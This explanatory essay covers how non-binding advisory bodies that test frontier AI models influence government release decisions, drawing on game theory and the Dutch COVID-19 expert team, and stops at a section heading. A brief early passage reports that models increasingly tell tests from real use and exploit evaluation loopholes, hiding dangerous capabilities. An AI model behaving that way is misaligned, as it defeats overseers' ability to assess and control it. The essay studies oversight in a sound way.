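# Non-binding advisory bodies for frontier AI evaluation and their influence on government decisions

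## What is an advisory body without decision rights, and what does it mean to heed one?

An advisory body is a group of experts or officials whom a government appoints to inform a decision that someone else makes. Governments consult such bodies on medicines, epidemics, the stability of banks and, since about 2023, artificial intelligence. Many have no decision rights, meaning they have no legal authority to permit, forbid, delay or impose conditions on the thing they advise on. Under the U.S. Code, federal advisory committees serve "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and only the President or a federal officer may decide what action to take on the matters they report on.

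With AI, the practical question is whether a warning from testers who cannot block a release makes any difference, and how anyone would find out afterwards. Suppose a government's testers find, four days before a company plans to release a new AI model, that the model can break into a water utility's control network with no human help. The testers cannot stop the release, but they can tell a minister, who may have no power to stop it either. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control over AI laboratories, describes a field in which the companies both build the models and make the decisions, and in which at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

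Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "general-purpose" as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. An evaluation is structured testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, before or after release. A deployment decision is a decision to release a model, restrict it, suspend it or restore access to it. One model can be subject to several deployment decisions, so advice that comes too late for its release may still be in time for a restriction.

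An evaluation is harder to act on than a crash test. A crash test hits a fixed design with a known force, so the next car off the line will crumple in much the same way. An evaluation result holds for one version of a model, with particular safeguards on or off and a particular amount of effort by the testers, and it may change if any of these changes. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that even a sound score is difficult to apply to conditions outside the test. A minister who hears of the water-utility result will therefore also hear, probably from the company, that the testers used an early version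 or an unrealistic setup, which may be true.

### Six forms of advice, from finding to order

Advice varies in how much it constrains the recipient. The table shows six wordings of the invented finding about the water utility.

| Form | The finding in that form | What the recipient remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | With its safeguards on, the model broke into a copy of a water utility's control network in 6 of 20 attempts. | Anything, including nothing |
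| Points of attention | We ask the minister to weigh the model's ability to break into water networks, and the old software that many small utilities run. | Anything, after some thought about the matters named |
| Options | The minister can let the release go ahead, ask the company to admit only vetted security firms at first, or ask for a four-week delay. A delay gives utilities time to repair their software, but it also keeps the model from the people who defend them. | Choose among the courses set out, or find another |
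| Recommendation | We advise the minister to ask for a four-week delay. | Reject it without giving a reason |
| Recommendation with a duty to respond | We advise the minister to ask for a four-week delay. By law the minister must do so within two days or publish the reasons for refusing. | Reject it, but only with reasons |
| Binding order | The company may not release the model until it has passed a repeat of this test. | Comply, or go to court |

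Only the order requires decision rights, and a body that can issue one is no longer merely advisory on that matter. The order goes directly to the company, while everything above it in the table goes to a minister, who must act before the release changes.

The AI bodies usually produce findings. The report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes no specific policy recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers, took a similar approach when it began as the AI Safety Institute. According to the trade association techUK (2024), it intended its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as judgements that a system was "safe" or "unsafe". Findings still involve some judgement, however. Somebody chose to test water networks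 and to report this result among hundreds, and "6 of 20" gives a different impression from "failed in 14 of 20".

With points of attention, an advisory body goes a step further and tells the minister what matters, but leaves open what to do about it. The term translates the Dutch *aandachtspunten*, which appears in the subtitle of *Fit voor het najaar* (2022), the first advice of the Maatschappelijk Impact Team (Societal Impact Team), a Dutch panel on the social effects of pandemic policy. The document also contains plain recommendations, and bodies often mix the forms like this.

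The step from options to a recommendation matters most to anyone who later wants to check what happened. A recommendation names a course of action, so an observer can compare it with the decision. Points of attention don't allow that comparison because they name no course of action. A minister who allows the model's release on schedule can truthfully claim to have weighed the danger to water networks, and no document will contradict the claim.

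European financial supervision includes a duty to respond to advice. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The Czech National Bank's *ESRB Warnings and Recommendations* explains that the board issues warnings, which name a risk, and recommendations, which name a remedy. After a warning, it continues to monitor the risk and may issue a recommendation. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page describes an "act or explain" mechanism for recommendations, similar to "comply or explain" in other fields. Recipients still decide whether to act, but the legal text, reproduced by the database Better Regulation, obliges them to report what they have done and to "substantiate any inaction" in writing. If the board finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the supervisory authorities concerned.

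The scale measures constraint, not influence. A finding alone can alarm a minister into acting the same day, while an authority with strong powers can leave them unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. FINMA used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

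### Why a body might stop at points of attention

Some advisory bodies choose to give weaker forms of advice, while others have to. The simplest reason is limited expertise. People who know how to make a model attack a network may know very little about how fast a water company can repair its software, how much a delay would harm the hospitals waiting for the model, or whether the minister has a legal basis for requesting one. They can say that the danger deserves weight, but they would need this other knowledge to recommend a delay of four weeks.

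Respect for elected authority is another reason to leave decisions with government. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but it cannot settle which error a country should prefer to risk, and there is a good case for leaving that choice to people whom voters can remove. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes several roles an adviser can take. A "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual questions, an "honest broker" sets out the options without recommending one, and an "issue advocate" tries to narrow the options, often to one. Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he worries that authoritative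 advisory bodies slide into it and lose their legitimacy. He thinks committees are better suited than individuals to arbitrating and brokering, since any one expert has biases.

Disagreement among the members can have the same effect. Ten experts may all consider the water-utility result serious but split evenly on a delay. Points of attention give them a text that all ten can sign, but it hides the split from the minister, who might have found it informative. A body can also publish the disagreement. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Instellingsbesluit Commissie Maatschappelijk Impact Team* (2022), the decree that set up the Dutch government's Societal Impact Team, required the team to include dissenting views in the advice itself.

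Ministry officials may also have a political motive to ask for something milder than a recommendation. If a minister rejects a published recommendation, the opposition can use that against the minister, especially if something later goes wrong. Whoever frames the request has a large say in the form of the reply. This motive is hard to prove in any single case because there is usually an innocent explanation, such as that a new panel may not be ready for more or that the question may still be open.

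Pielke's framework raises two objections to stopping short of a recommendation. He warns of the "stealth issue advocate", who hides a preference behind a show of neutral science. A body can easily do this with points of attention. If it asks the minister to weigh the danger to water networks, the weakness of every safeguard and the ease of a short delay, it has recommended a delay without having to defend one. He also observes that an expert's proper role is very different when a tornado is approaching than in a national debate on abortion. When everyone shares the goal and time is short, an expert who knows where the shelter is should point to it. Much of the dispute over what AI evaluators ought to tell governments is about which of these situations a release resembles. It looks much like the tornado when evaluators have a working attack four days before the launch, but the broader question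 of how much risk a society should accept in return for a useful technology does not.

### What it means to heed advice

To heed advice, in the sense that matters for judging these bodies, is to decide differently because of it. The difference may lie in what the decision-maker decided, in when, or in the conditions attached. Three other things look much like heeding from the outside:

- **Being consulted.** The minister gives the testers an hour on Tuesday, thanks them, and lets the release go ahead on Friday as planned.
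- **Being agreed with.** The minister had already resolved on Monday to ask for a delay, after a call from the intelligence service, and on Tuesday the testers recommend the same.
- **Being cited afterwards.** The minister wants the delay because of a trade dispute with the company's home country and puts the test result in the press release because it sounds better.

Advice can also influence a decision when the minister rejects the recommendation or the release date stays the same. If the testers recommend a four-week delay, the minister might refuse but persuade the company to restrict the model's hacking functions to vetted customers. The minister has then rejected the recommendation but heeded the advice, because the model is released on different terms. If the test instead finds nothing alarming and the minister drops a plan to ask for a delay, the advice has decided the outcome even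 though the release date hasn't changed.

To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what a specific decision-maker would have decided without the advice. In the water-utility story, the testers may sway the minister completely while the company ignores the minister. The government would then have heeded the advice, even though the release went ahead unaltered. Bengio and colleagues report a case in which companies made the decision. Several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The order of events suggests that the testing caused the change in release conditions. To credit an outside body with that change, one would still need to know who ran the tests and whether the companies had planned the safeguards anyway.

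No document can prove what a government would have decided without the advice, but some evidence comes close. The best is a pair of dated drafts of the decision, one from before the advice arrived and one from after, that show a change. A changed condition is nearly as good when it matches a detail that only the testers had raised. If they alone had named a particular function of the model and the minister then asks the company to disable it, coincidence is unlikely. Testimony helps less, because witnesses have reasons to slant it. Ministers like to credit experts with unpopular measures and themselves with popular ones, and advisers rarely play down their own importance. Timing alone proves little, because between the advice and the decision a newspaper may have run the story, a rival may have postponed its own launch, or the company's lawyers may have become alarmed.

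Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that would supply much of this evidence. Before acting on a decision, a laboratory would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and in what terms, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would later add what happened. They regard the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything, as the most telling figure about control. They want the same record kept in banks, hospitals and ministries, wherever people act on what a frontier system tells them. A ministry could also keep one for its decisions about a model's release. The count can mislead, because a decision can change after a challenge for some other reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that if someone logs the challenge only after the decision is past, the record shows that dissent was heard, but not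 whether it could have changed anything.

Such evidence is often missing. Ministries have little reason to record what they would have done without their advisers, and when time is short, much of the advice is given by phone. Advisory bodies also withhold some of the evidence. According to techUK, AISI planned from the start to publish only selected results and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that in 2024 AISI declined to state publicly which companies' models it had tested. The ESRB decides case by case whether to make a recommendation public. Civil servants may also merge several bodies' advice into one memo before the minister sees any of it.

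Public records show disputes over advice more readily than quiet acceptance of it. A quarrel between advisers and a minister leaves leaks, hearings and angry interviews, whereas a minister who quietly takes a warning and gets a release postponed may leave no record. The absence of any public sign that a government heeded its testers is therefore weak evidence that it ignored them, and in many cases outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

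## How can advice without power change a decision?

An advisory body without the power to make decisions has at least five ways to influence a minister. It can supply information the minister lacked, publish a warning that is politically risky to ignore, or affect when a question comes up and how it is framed. It can also lend its authority to a decision the minister already favours, or take the blame for one the public dislikes. Any of these can fail, and a body can do excellent technical work without changing any decisions.

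### Five routes of influence

The most obvious way advice can change a decision is by giving officials new information. In the water-utility case, the minister would ask for a delay because of the testers' result. Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the US government used research, thought such direct effects were rare. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, lists the conditions she thought had to coincide. Officials must face a well-defined decision and have the jurisdiction to make it. Clear findings must reach them while they are still deciding, and must not run counter to strong political interests. An AI release meets some of these conditions unusually well, since it involves one product and one date. But a minister lacks jurisdiction wherever no law allows them to stop the release. Weiss was also writing about social science, and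 a working attack on a water network is harder to dispute than a study of school reform.

Information can also influence officials gradually. Weiss, quoted by Conaway, wrote in 1977 that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". After reading a series of test reports, a ministry might learn to ask about hacking ability before every launch, even if no single report changed a decision.

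A published warning gives a minister more to lose by ignoring it, even if the minister doesn't believe it. If attackers later use the model to shut down a water supply, journalists will print the warning next to the date on which the minister received it. This pressure works only if the warning is specific enough for critics to show that the minister ignored it, and if voters blame the minister as well as the company. A government can avoid the pressure by keeping reports confidential, and the halt to publications at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing center, removed it there. Warnings also lose force when a body issues them about every model, because the next minister can point to a long list of earlier warnings that no harm followed.

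Timing matters because options disappear as a launch approaches. Two weeks before a release, a minister can ask the company for another safeguard, but on the last evening a postponement may be the only thing left to request. A body that chooses its own subjects can also raise a danger that the ministry would have preferred to leave alone. However, advisers often don't control when they give advice, because the company decides when they get access to the model and the ministry decides when to ask. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) describes one such case, the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated purpose of supplying research to improve EU policy. The network published a study of asylum reception systems in May 2006, when the directive on the subject was already in force.

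Advice can change a decision by helping a minister who has already made up their mind to persuade others. For example, a minister may want a delay that the cabinet opposes, and a report from a respected body can persuade a cabinet that would otherwise have refused. The minister can use advice this way only when the experts agree with them. But if the body always supports the minister, opponents will eventually treat it as part of the minister's staff, and it will lose its authority.

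Experts can also take the blame for an unpopular decision, which lets a minister act more boldly. Dutch ministers did so early in the COVID-19 crisis, when they relied on the Outbreak Management Team, the government's expert team on infectious disease. The advice has to name a course of action, because a minister can hardly claim that a list of points to consider required a delay. Experts who expect to take the blame may therefore word their advice more vaguely, which leaves the minister exposed and less willing to act. A minister who can cite a clean test result also has less to fear from allowing a model's release. The UK institute made its results harder to use in this way when it chose not to judge systems "safe".

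### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how information and political consequences work together. A minister thinks there is a 2% chance that releasing a model will lead to serious harm, which would be a loss of 100 in some common unit. A delay would be a loss of 5 and, for simplicity, would prevent the harm entirely. The expected loss from release is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than 5, so the minister allows the release. The minister would delay it only if the chance of harm were above 5%, since 0.05 × 100 = 5.

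Now suppose that a testing body warns about 80% of the models that would cause harm (its sensitivity) and wrongly warns about 10% of those that would not (its false-alarm rate). It issues a warning about this model. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of harm as the probability of a correct warning divided by the probability of any warning:

P(harm | warning) = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 0.14

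In whole numbers, 20 of 1,000 such models would cause harm, and the testers warn about 16 of them. They also warn about 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so 16 of their 114 warnings, or 14%, are correct. After a warning, the expected loss from release is about 14, so the minister holds the model back. Most of the warnings are wrong, but they are still worth heeding because the harm would be so much worse than the delay.

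Suppose instead that the body sends a point of attention, with wording so broad that it would apply to 40% of harmless models:

P(harm | point of attention) = 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.98 × 0.40) = 0.016 ÷ 0.408 ≈ 0.04

The minister's estimate of the danger has doubled, but it is still below 5%, so the release goes ahead.

| What the minister receives | Chance of harm | Expected cost of release | Cost of delay | Choice |
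|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Clear warning | 14% | 14 | 5 | Hold |
| Vague point of attention | 4% | 4 | 5 | Release |
| Clear warning, expensive delay | 14% | 14 | 20 | Release |
| Clear warning, expensive delay, publication | 14% | 22 | 20 | Hold |

The minister is right to ignore the vague note, which contains real information but not enough to justify a different decision. Over 1,000 models, delaying after each of the 408 notes would lead to a loss of 2,040, and the four dangerous models that the testers missed would add 400. The total of 2,440 is more than the loss of 2,000 from releasing everything. With the clear warnings, the total falls to 970, of which 570 comes from 114 delays and 400 from the four misses.

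If a delay causes a loss of 20, perhaps because hospitals are waiting for the model, even the clear warning won't prevent its release, because the expected loss from release is only 14 (0.14 × 100). Publishing the warning can change that decision. Suppose a minister who ignored a public warning would suffer a political loss of 60 if harm followed. The minister's total loss from harm would then be 160 instead of 100, and the expected loss would be about 22 (0.14 × 160). Since this is more than 20, the minister holds the model back, even though the testers have found nothing new.

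Publishing advice makes it more powerful whether or not it is worth following, so whether that result is good depends on whose losses the numbers include. If 100 and 20 are the true losses to society, releasing the model was the better choice, and fear of blame has pushed the minister into the worse one. If the minister had been undercounting the harm, for instance because most of it would fall abroad or after the next election, fear of blame corrects the error.

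On this calculation, a company might also defeat a warning without refuting it. At a delay cost of 5, the warning changes the decision only if the minister believes the false-alarm rate is below about 31%. The company could concede every detail of the water-network test and argue that these testers wrongly flag about a third of harmless models. If the minister believes this, the estimated chance of harm is just under 5% and the release goes ahead. The claim is hard to check when the body is new and has issued only a few warnings.

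### When the adviser and the minister want different things

A minister may also doubt the testers' motives. People whose job is to look for dangers may want more caution than the minister does, and may shade their reports accordingly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a decision-maker knows an adviser's interests differ from their own, the adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Later economists call this kind of advice "cheap talk", because the adviser gives up nothing by sending a message and the recipient cannot verify it.

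In the simplest version, the uniform-quadratic case, the danger of a model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows this number. The minister chooses how strict to be on the same scale and wants the strictness to equal the danger. The adviser wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, which the minister knows. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and their own ideal.

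The adviser cannot credibly report an exact figure under these conditions. Suppose that *b* is 0.05 and the minister takes every report at face value. An adviser who observes a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the preferred response. The minister would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would have to exaggerate further, and so on. Coarse grades solve this problem. If the adviser can only choose between "low", "medium" and "high", and the minister responds to each with the middle of its range, the adviser cannot exaggerate slightly. Calling a medium danger "high" would usually lead to a stricter response than even the adviser wants.

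The number of grades depends on the bias. At the border between two grades, the adviser must be indifferent between them, so the adviser's ideal must lie halfway between the two responses. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a game theory course at MIT, derives from this that each cutoff equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*. Every range is therefore 4*b* wider than the range below it. If the lowest range has width *w*, the widths of *N* ranges add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. That sum has to equal 1, the length of the scale, and *w* has to be positive, which gives the condition

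2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

In Crawford and Sobel's (1982) example, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 can convey three grades of advice but not four. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the adviser can convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such grades exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

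The grades are also uneven. With a bias of 0.05, they run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. An adviser who leans towards caution can make fine distinctions among mild dangers but can't credibly distinguish a serious danger from a catastrophic one, because the top grade covers more than half the scale. A reassuring report from the same adviser is precise and believable. Advice may therefore be vague because a suspicious minister wouldn't believe anything more precise, and not because the adviser is timid or under political pressure.

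Several of the assumptions fail for a public body that tests AI models. The most important is the assumption that nobody can check the message, which fails because testers can hand over their logs or let another laboratory repeat the attack. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. An evaluation contains both findings that others can verify, such as that the model broke into the network, and judgements that they can't, such as that criminals are likely to use it within a month. The limit on the number of grades applies much more to the judgements than to the findings.

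The model also covers only one decision, while a public body has a reputation to protect. This usually encourages honesty, since governments may ignore a body that has exaggerated before. But it can also lead a new body to soften an alarming result, because a warning that seems implausible would make the body look incompetent. Reputation is also a poor check on warnings that governments heed. If no harm follows a delay, nobody learns whether harm would have occurred without it, so the testers get neither credit for a correct warning nor blame for a false one.

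Other changes to the setting give the adviser more room:

- **More than one exchange.** Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a longer conversation improves on the simple case for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. Some communication is therefore possible above 0.25, where a single message would convey nothing.
- **More than one danger.** Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who only wants to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. Similarly, a minister who discounts everything the testers say about the overall level of danger might still trust them to rank water networks above power stations. Points of attention can do this well.
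- **More than one audience.** Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, showed that an adviser who could inform two recipients with private messages can also inform them with public ones. A ministry that wants secrecy for the sake of frank advice gets no general support from this model.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that the minister knows the size of the bias. When people dispute a release, they also dispute the bias. The company will call the testers alarmists, while campaigners may say they are too close to the company, and a minister who can't tell which is true does not know how far to discount the advice.

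### Credible, relevant and legitimate

Testers have to convince people besides the minister, because the company, other ministries, parliament and the press can all dispute a finding or obstruct a decision based on it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, asked why only some scientific work influences action on development and the environment. They concluded that such work is more likely to influence action if it makes information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

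According to *From regional climate models to usable information*, a later paper that uses these criteria, information is credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient, or relevant, if it meets the needs of decision-makers. It is legitimate if its producers were fair and unbiased and considered the values and interests of those concerned. Information needs enough of each quality, and more of one cannot make up for too little of another. The water-network result would be credible if a second team could reproduce it, salient if it concerned the version about to go on sale, and legitimate if the company had a fair chance to respond before the minister saw it.

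Meeting one criterion can make it harder to meet another. Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues examined such trade-offs in a working paper on cases that included El Niño forecasts in southern Africa and fisheries in the North Atlantic. In AI testing, the most likely source of conflict is time. Another month of tests would make the result more credible, but it would arrive after the launch. Giving the company a week to reply would make the process fairer, but it would also give the company time to lobby the minister. Inviting its engineers to help design the test might satisfy the company but convince everyone else that the testers are not independent.

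The evidence for this account is broad. *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies it to eruption warnings, notes that Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies. But the account is hard to test, because when a government ignores a report, an observer can nearly always find someone who thought the report irrelevant or the process unfair. To avoid explaining every failure in hindsight, they would have to judge the three qualities before learning the decision. Most of the original cases also concerned resources that governments manage for years, and it isn't clear how much legitimacy a body can build in the four days before a launch.

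### Expertise as a symbol

A minister may also want experts for reasons that have little to do with what they find. Weiss described a "tactical" use of research, in which an agency commissions a study to deflect criticism or associates itself with well-known researchers for their prestige. She also described a "political" use, in which decision-makers have already taken a position and use research to support it. She thought such research can still matter because it helps the side arguing for its conclusions.

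Boswell predicts when organisations will use expert knowledge in different ways. She distinguishes instrumental use, which improves what an organisation does, from two symbolic uses. In the legitimising use, an organisation consults experts to show that it is competent and deserves its role. In the substantiating use, it looks for findings that support a policy it already prefers. She expects instrumental use when others judge an organisation by its results, and legitimising use when they judge it by its statements and formal decisions. She expects substantiating use when a policy is controversial and the opponents accept that evidence can settle the dispute.

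Boswell's study of the European Migration Network supported much of this. She interviewed nine officials, surveyed ten, and observed three of the network's meetings. Apart from the few people who ran the network, hardly anyone in the Commission department it served knew about its studies. Officials still got their information from research institutes and conferences, but the Commission printed brochures about the network and sent its reports to members of the European Parliament. When the summary of the network's first large study, on the effects of immigration, proved controversial, the Commission cancelled the launch planned for summer 2005 and released the report the following March after substantial editing.

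Boswell chose a case where she expected to find symbolic use, and she presents it as an illustration, not a rigorous test, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The network also changed from about 2004, when the Commission began choosing more studies with upcoming decisions in mind. Some officials hoped that discussing sensitive subjects in the network would accustom national governments to cooperating on them. A body that begins as a display can therefore acquire some influence later.

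A government that cannot legally stop the release of an AI model has few results of its own for voters to judge. It can still show them that it takes the danger seriously, and a testing institute full of respected researchers is an excellent way to do so. If Boswell's theory is right, such a government would value the institute highly even if the institute's findings never changed a decision.

### Where the accounts disagree

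The three accounts lead to different expectations about the same events. The table applies each of them to a testing body and a minister.

| Event | Crawford and Sobel | Cash and colleagues | Boswell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers become more accurate | The minister learns more only if their interests are close enough | Advice gains influence if it is also relevant and legitimate | The ministry gains prestige, and decisions may stay the same |
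| The minister appoints a loyal ally to lead the body | The minister can believe more of what it reports | Outsiders trust it less | It becomes less useful for impressing outsiders |
| The findings contradict the minister's preferred course | The minister adjusts as far as the message is believable | The minister is more likely to act if the advice meets all three criteria | A minister looking for support plays the findings down |
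| The report arrives after the decision | It has no effect on the decision | It is no longer relevant to that decision | The ministry can still publicise it |

The second row poses a dilemma for anyone designing such a body. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the minister learns most from an adviser with similar preferences, which favours appointing someone the minister knows and trusts. Cash and colleagues argue that the advice also needs legitimacy with people who may not trust the minister. An adviser close to the minister may get a frank warning across in private but then fail to persuade parliament, while a more distant adviser may have the opposite problem.

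Every account expects a minister to accept welcome advice that arrives on time, so unwelcome findings and late reports test the accounts better. Boswell suggests other signs to look for. Officials who want information for their own decisions help choose the questions and read the answers closely, but have no particular reason to publicise this. Officials who want legitimacy publicise the work widely but have looser ties to the researchers. Those who want support for a policy publicise selectively. To tell these motives apart, an observer would compare how a ministry handled its advisers' reports before each decision with what it told the public about them afterwards.

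## What happened between experts, ministries and the media in the Dutch COVID-19 crisis?

The Outbreak Management Team (OMT), a group of Dutch medical experts with no power to make decisions, advised the cabinet on COVID-19 from January 2020. During the first wave that spring, ministers adopted nearly all of its recommendations. This close match between advice and policy doesn't show how much the experts influenced the cabinet, because ministers and officials also influenced the questions the OMT answered, and perhaps the wording of its answers.

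Two investigations supply most of the evidence. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents and disasters without assigning blame, published three reports on the crisis between February 2022 and October 2023. The Dutch parliament later held an inquiry, with 51 hearings that ended on 10 September 2026, but the inquiry committee has not published any findings. According to Nieuws.nl's *Voorzitter coronacommissie* (2026), the committee went through about a million documents before the public hearings, and its chair, Daan de Kort, expects to present the report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the public must rely for much of what happened on testimony from witnesses, many of whom had their own conduct to defend.

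### From the experts' meeting to the cabinet

The Outbreak Management Team (OMT) meets only when existing guidelines are not enough to deal with an outbreak. The Centre for Infectious Disease Control, part of the national public health institute (RIVM), convenes the team, and the centre's director chairs it. Jaap van Dissel was the director in 2020. General practitioners, microbiologists, infectious-disease physicians and occupational health specialists have permanent representatives, and others, such as virologists and paediatricians, join when their expertise is relevant. Members speak in a personal capacity, and the meetings are confidential so that they can disagree freely.

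The advice then goes to the Bestuurlijk Afstemmingsoverleg (BAO), a committee of ministries, municipalities and municipal health services that judges whether the measures are administratively and politically feasible. The health minister then decides. From 3 March 2020, when the government activated its national crisis structure, a committee of ministers under Prime Minister Mark Rutte took over the main decisions. Under the original procedure, the government published the advice only after the decision, so outsiders couldn't compare the two in time to object.

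Van Dissel defended this division of labour at the inquiry. Skipr's *Van Dissel wilde met OMT wegblijven van politieke afwegingen* reported him saying that the BAO looked at the impact of measures, that politicians took the final decision, and that he had been extremely strict about keeping such matters out of the OMT. He tried to reach consensus but recalled real disagreements, such as whether primary schools should reopen fully or in stages. When members could not agree, the procedure allowed the OMT to set out several courses of action. Advice and policy were less separate in Van Dissel's own job, because the centre he directed also coordinated the control measures the minister chose.

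### The school closure of March 2020

The decision to close the schools shows how quickly others could override the OMT. On 10 March 2020, the government asked residents of Noord-Brabant, the southern province where the virus had spread most widely, to work from home if possible. Two days later it extended the request to the whole country but kept schools open. The OMT and the cabinet reasoned that children were not the main source of infection and should keep their social lives, and that their parents needed to be able to work (Wallenburg, Helderman and colleagues, 2021, *Unmasking a health care system*).

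The association of medical specialists then argued that not closing the schools immediately would be irresponsible. It pointed to Italy, where the virus had overwhelmed hospitals, and its appeal reached teachers and parents who were already worried. Two days later, on the evening of 15 March, the government announced that it would close schools, day care centres, universities, restaurants and many other facilities.

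The cabinet closed the schools, abandoning a position it shared with its own expert team, after other doctors contradicted that team in public. Wallenburg and colleagues treat the episode as an example of the media's role in Dutch policy. The order of events suggests that these doctors changed the decision, but infections were also rising fast, and ministers might have closed the schools within days anyway.

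Three mayors in Noord-Brabant put pressure on the cabinet the same weekend. According to Omroep Brabant's *Corona-enquête*, a live report on the inquiry, they planned a press conference for Sunday 15 March to close restaurants, gyms, saunas and swimming pools from that evening. The cabinet asked them to cancel it because it was preparing national measures. The mayors told the cabinet to hurry or they would act themselves, and agreed to cancel only if it adopted their package. They could make that threat because the Public Health Act gave regional authorities the power to close such places, a power the OMT did not have. Since the cabinet was already preparing national measures, the mayors may have affected the timing and content of the closures more than the decision to act.

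### How the OMT came to look like the decision-maker

Rutte publicly called the OMT's advice "sacred" and told a press conference in 2020 that the cabinet adopted it in principle, according to DutchNews.nl's *Rutte gave covid advisers too much weight, inquiry hears* (2026). Van Dissel helped him explain the strategy to the public and gave members of parliament technical briefings. The Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis Part 1* (2022) found that Van Dissel also had an advisory role in practically all of the government's crisis teams. People following the news could reasonably have concluded that Van Dissel was making the decisions.

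In a 2020 interview, Van Dissel described managing the pandemic as a relatively straightforward technical question. That view was defensible in the first weeks, when the crisis resembled Pielke's approaching tornado and most people agreed that the aim was to save lives and keep hospitals from overflowing. It became harder to defend as people began to disagree about how much schooling, income and freedom to give up to slow the virus.

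Jan Kluytmans, a microbiologist who sat on the OMT, told the inquiry on 1 June 2026 that ministers had made the team's role "too heavy". According to Omroep Brabant, he said the cabinet could depart from the advice whenever it wanted. The OMT did not mind which of its proposed measures ministers chose, as long as together they reduced the outbreak. Some of the measures, such as a curfew, were hard to reconcile with the constitution, and Kluytmans said a prime minister who adopted them unquestioningly was responsible for doing so. His account suits the experts because it blames the cabinet for unpopular measures, but the formal procedure did give the cabinet the power to decide.

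Lisa Westerveld, a left-wing member of parliament, accused the cabinet of hiding behind the OMT. According to Nieuws.nl's *Westerveld* (2026), she said it often suited ministers to explain a difficult decision by saying the OMT had advised it. When she read the advice herself, she sometimes found only that the cabinet could consider a measure. That is closer to a point of attention than to a recommendation, but if Westerveld is right, ministers could still hide behind it, since most people who watch a press conference never read the advice.

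Hugo de Jonge, the health minister at the time, denied that the cabinet had ever hidden behind the OMT. But he conceded, according to Nieuws.nl's *De Jonge*, that it had sometimes cited the advice without making clear how ministers had weighed it, which would have looked much the same to the public. He also admitted that politicians had sometimes "outsourced" hard choices by asking very detailed questions, such as whether nightlife venues could open between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. with a maximum of 60 decibels. He imagined the OMT thinking that ministers should do their own work. He thought the experts had overstepped too, sometimes giving very directive advice because they saw the suffering that both the virus and the measures caused around them.

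An advisory body can refuse questions that belong to someone else, though this is harder for experts when people are dying and the minister needs an answer that day. The cabinet regularly consulted the joint safety council of the country's mayors. Jack Mikkers, the mayor of Den Bosch, told the inquiry that the cabinet mainly wanted the council's approval, although it did change a number of measures on the council's advice. Omroep Brabant quoted him as saying that the council probably never turned down a question in the early months. Later in the crisis, the council told ministers that some matters were not for the mayors to decide.

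Van Dissel objected to what he called the politicisation of advice, according to *Journalist Eva Munnik* (Munnik, 2026), an opinion piece about his first hearing. He argued that if a government presents a political decision as a scientific one, anyone who opposes the decision appears to be denying the science. He thought this was wrong, because people could accept everything the OMT said about the virus and still object to a measure.

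### Pressure on the advice itself

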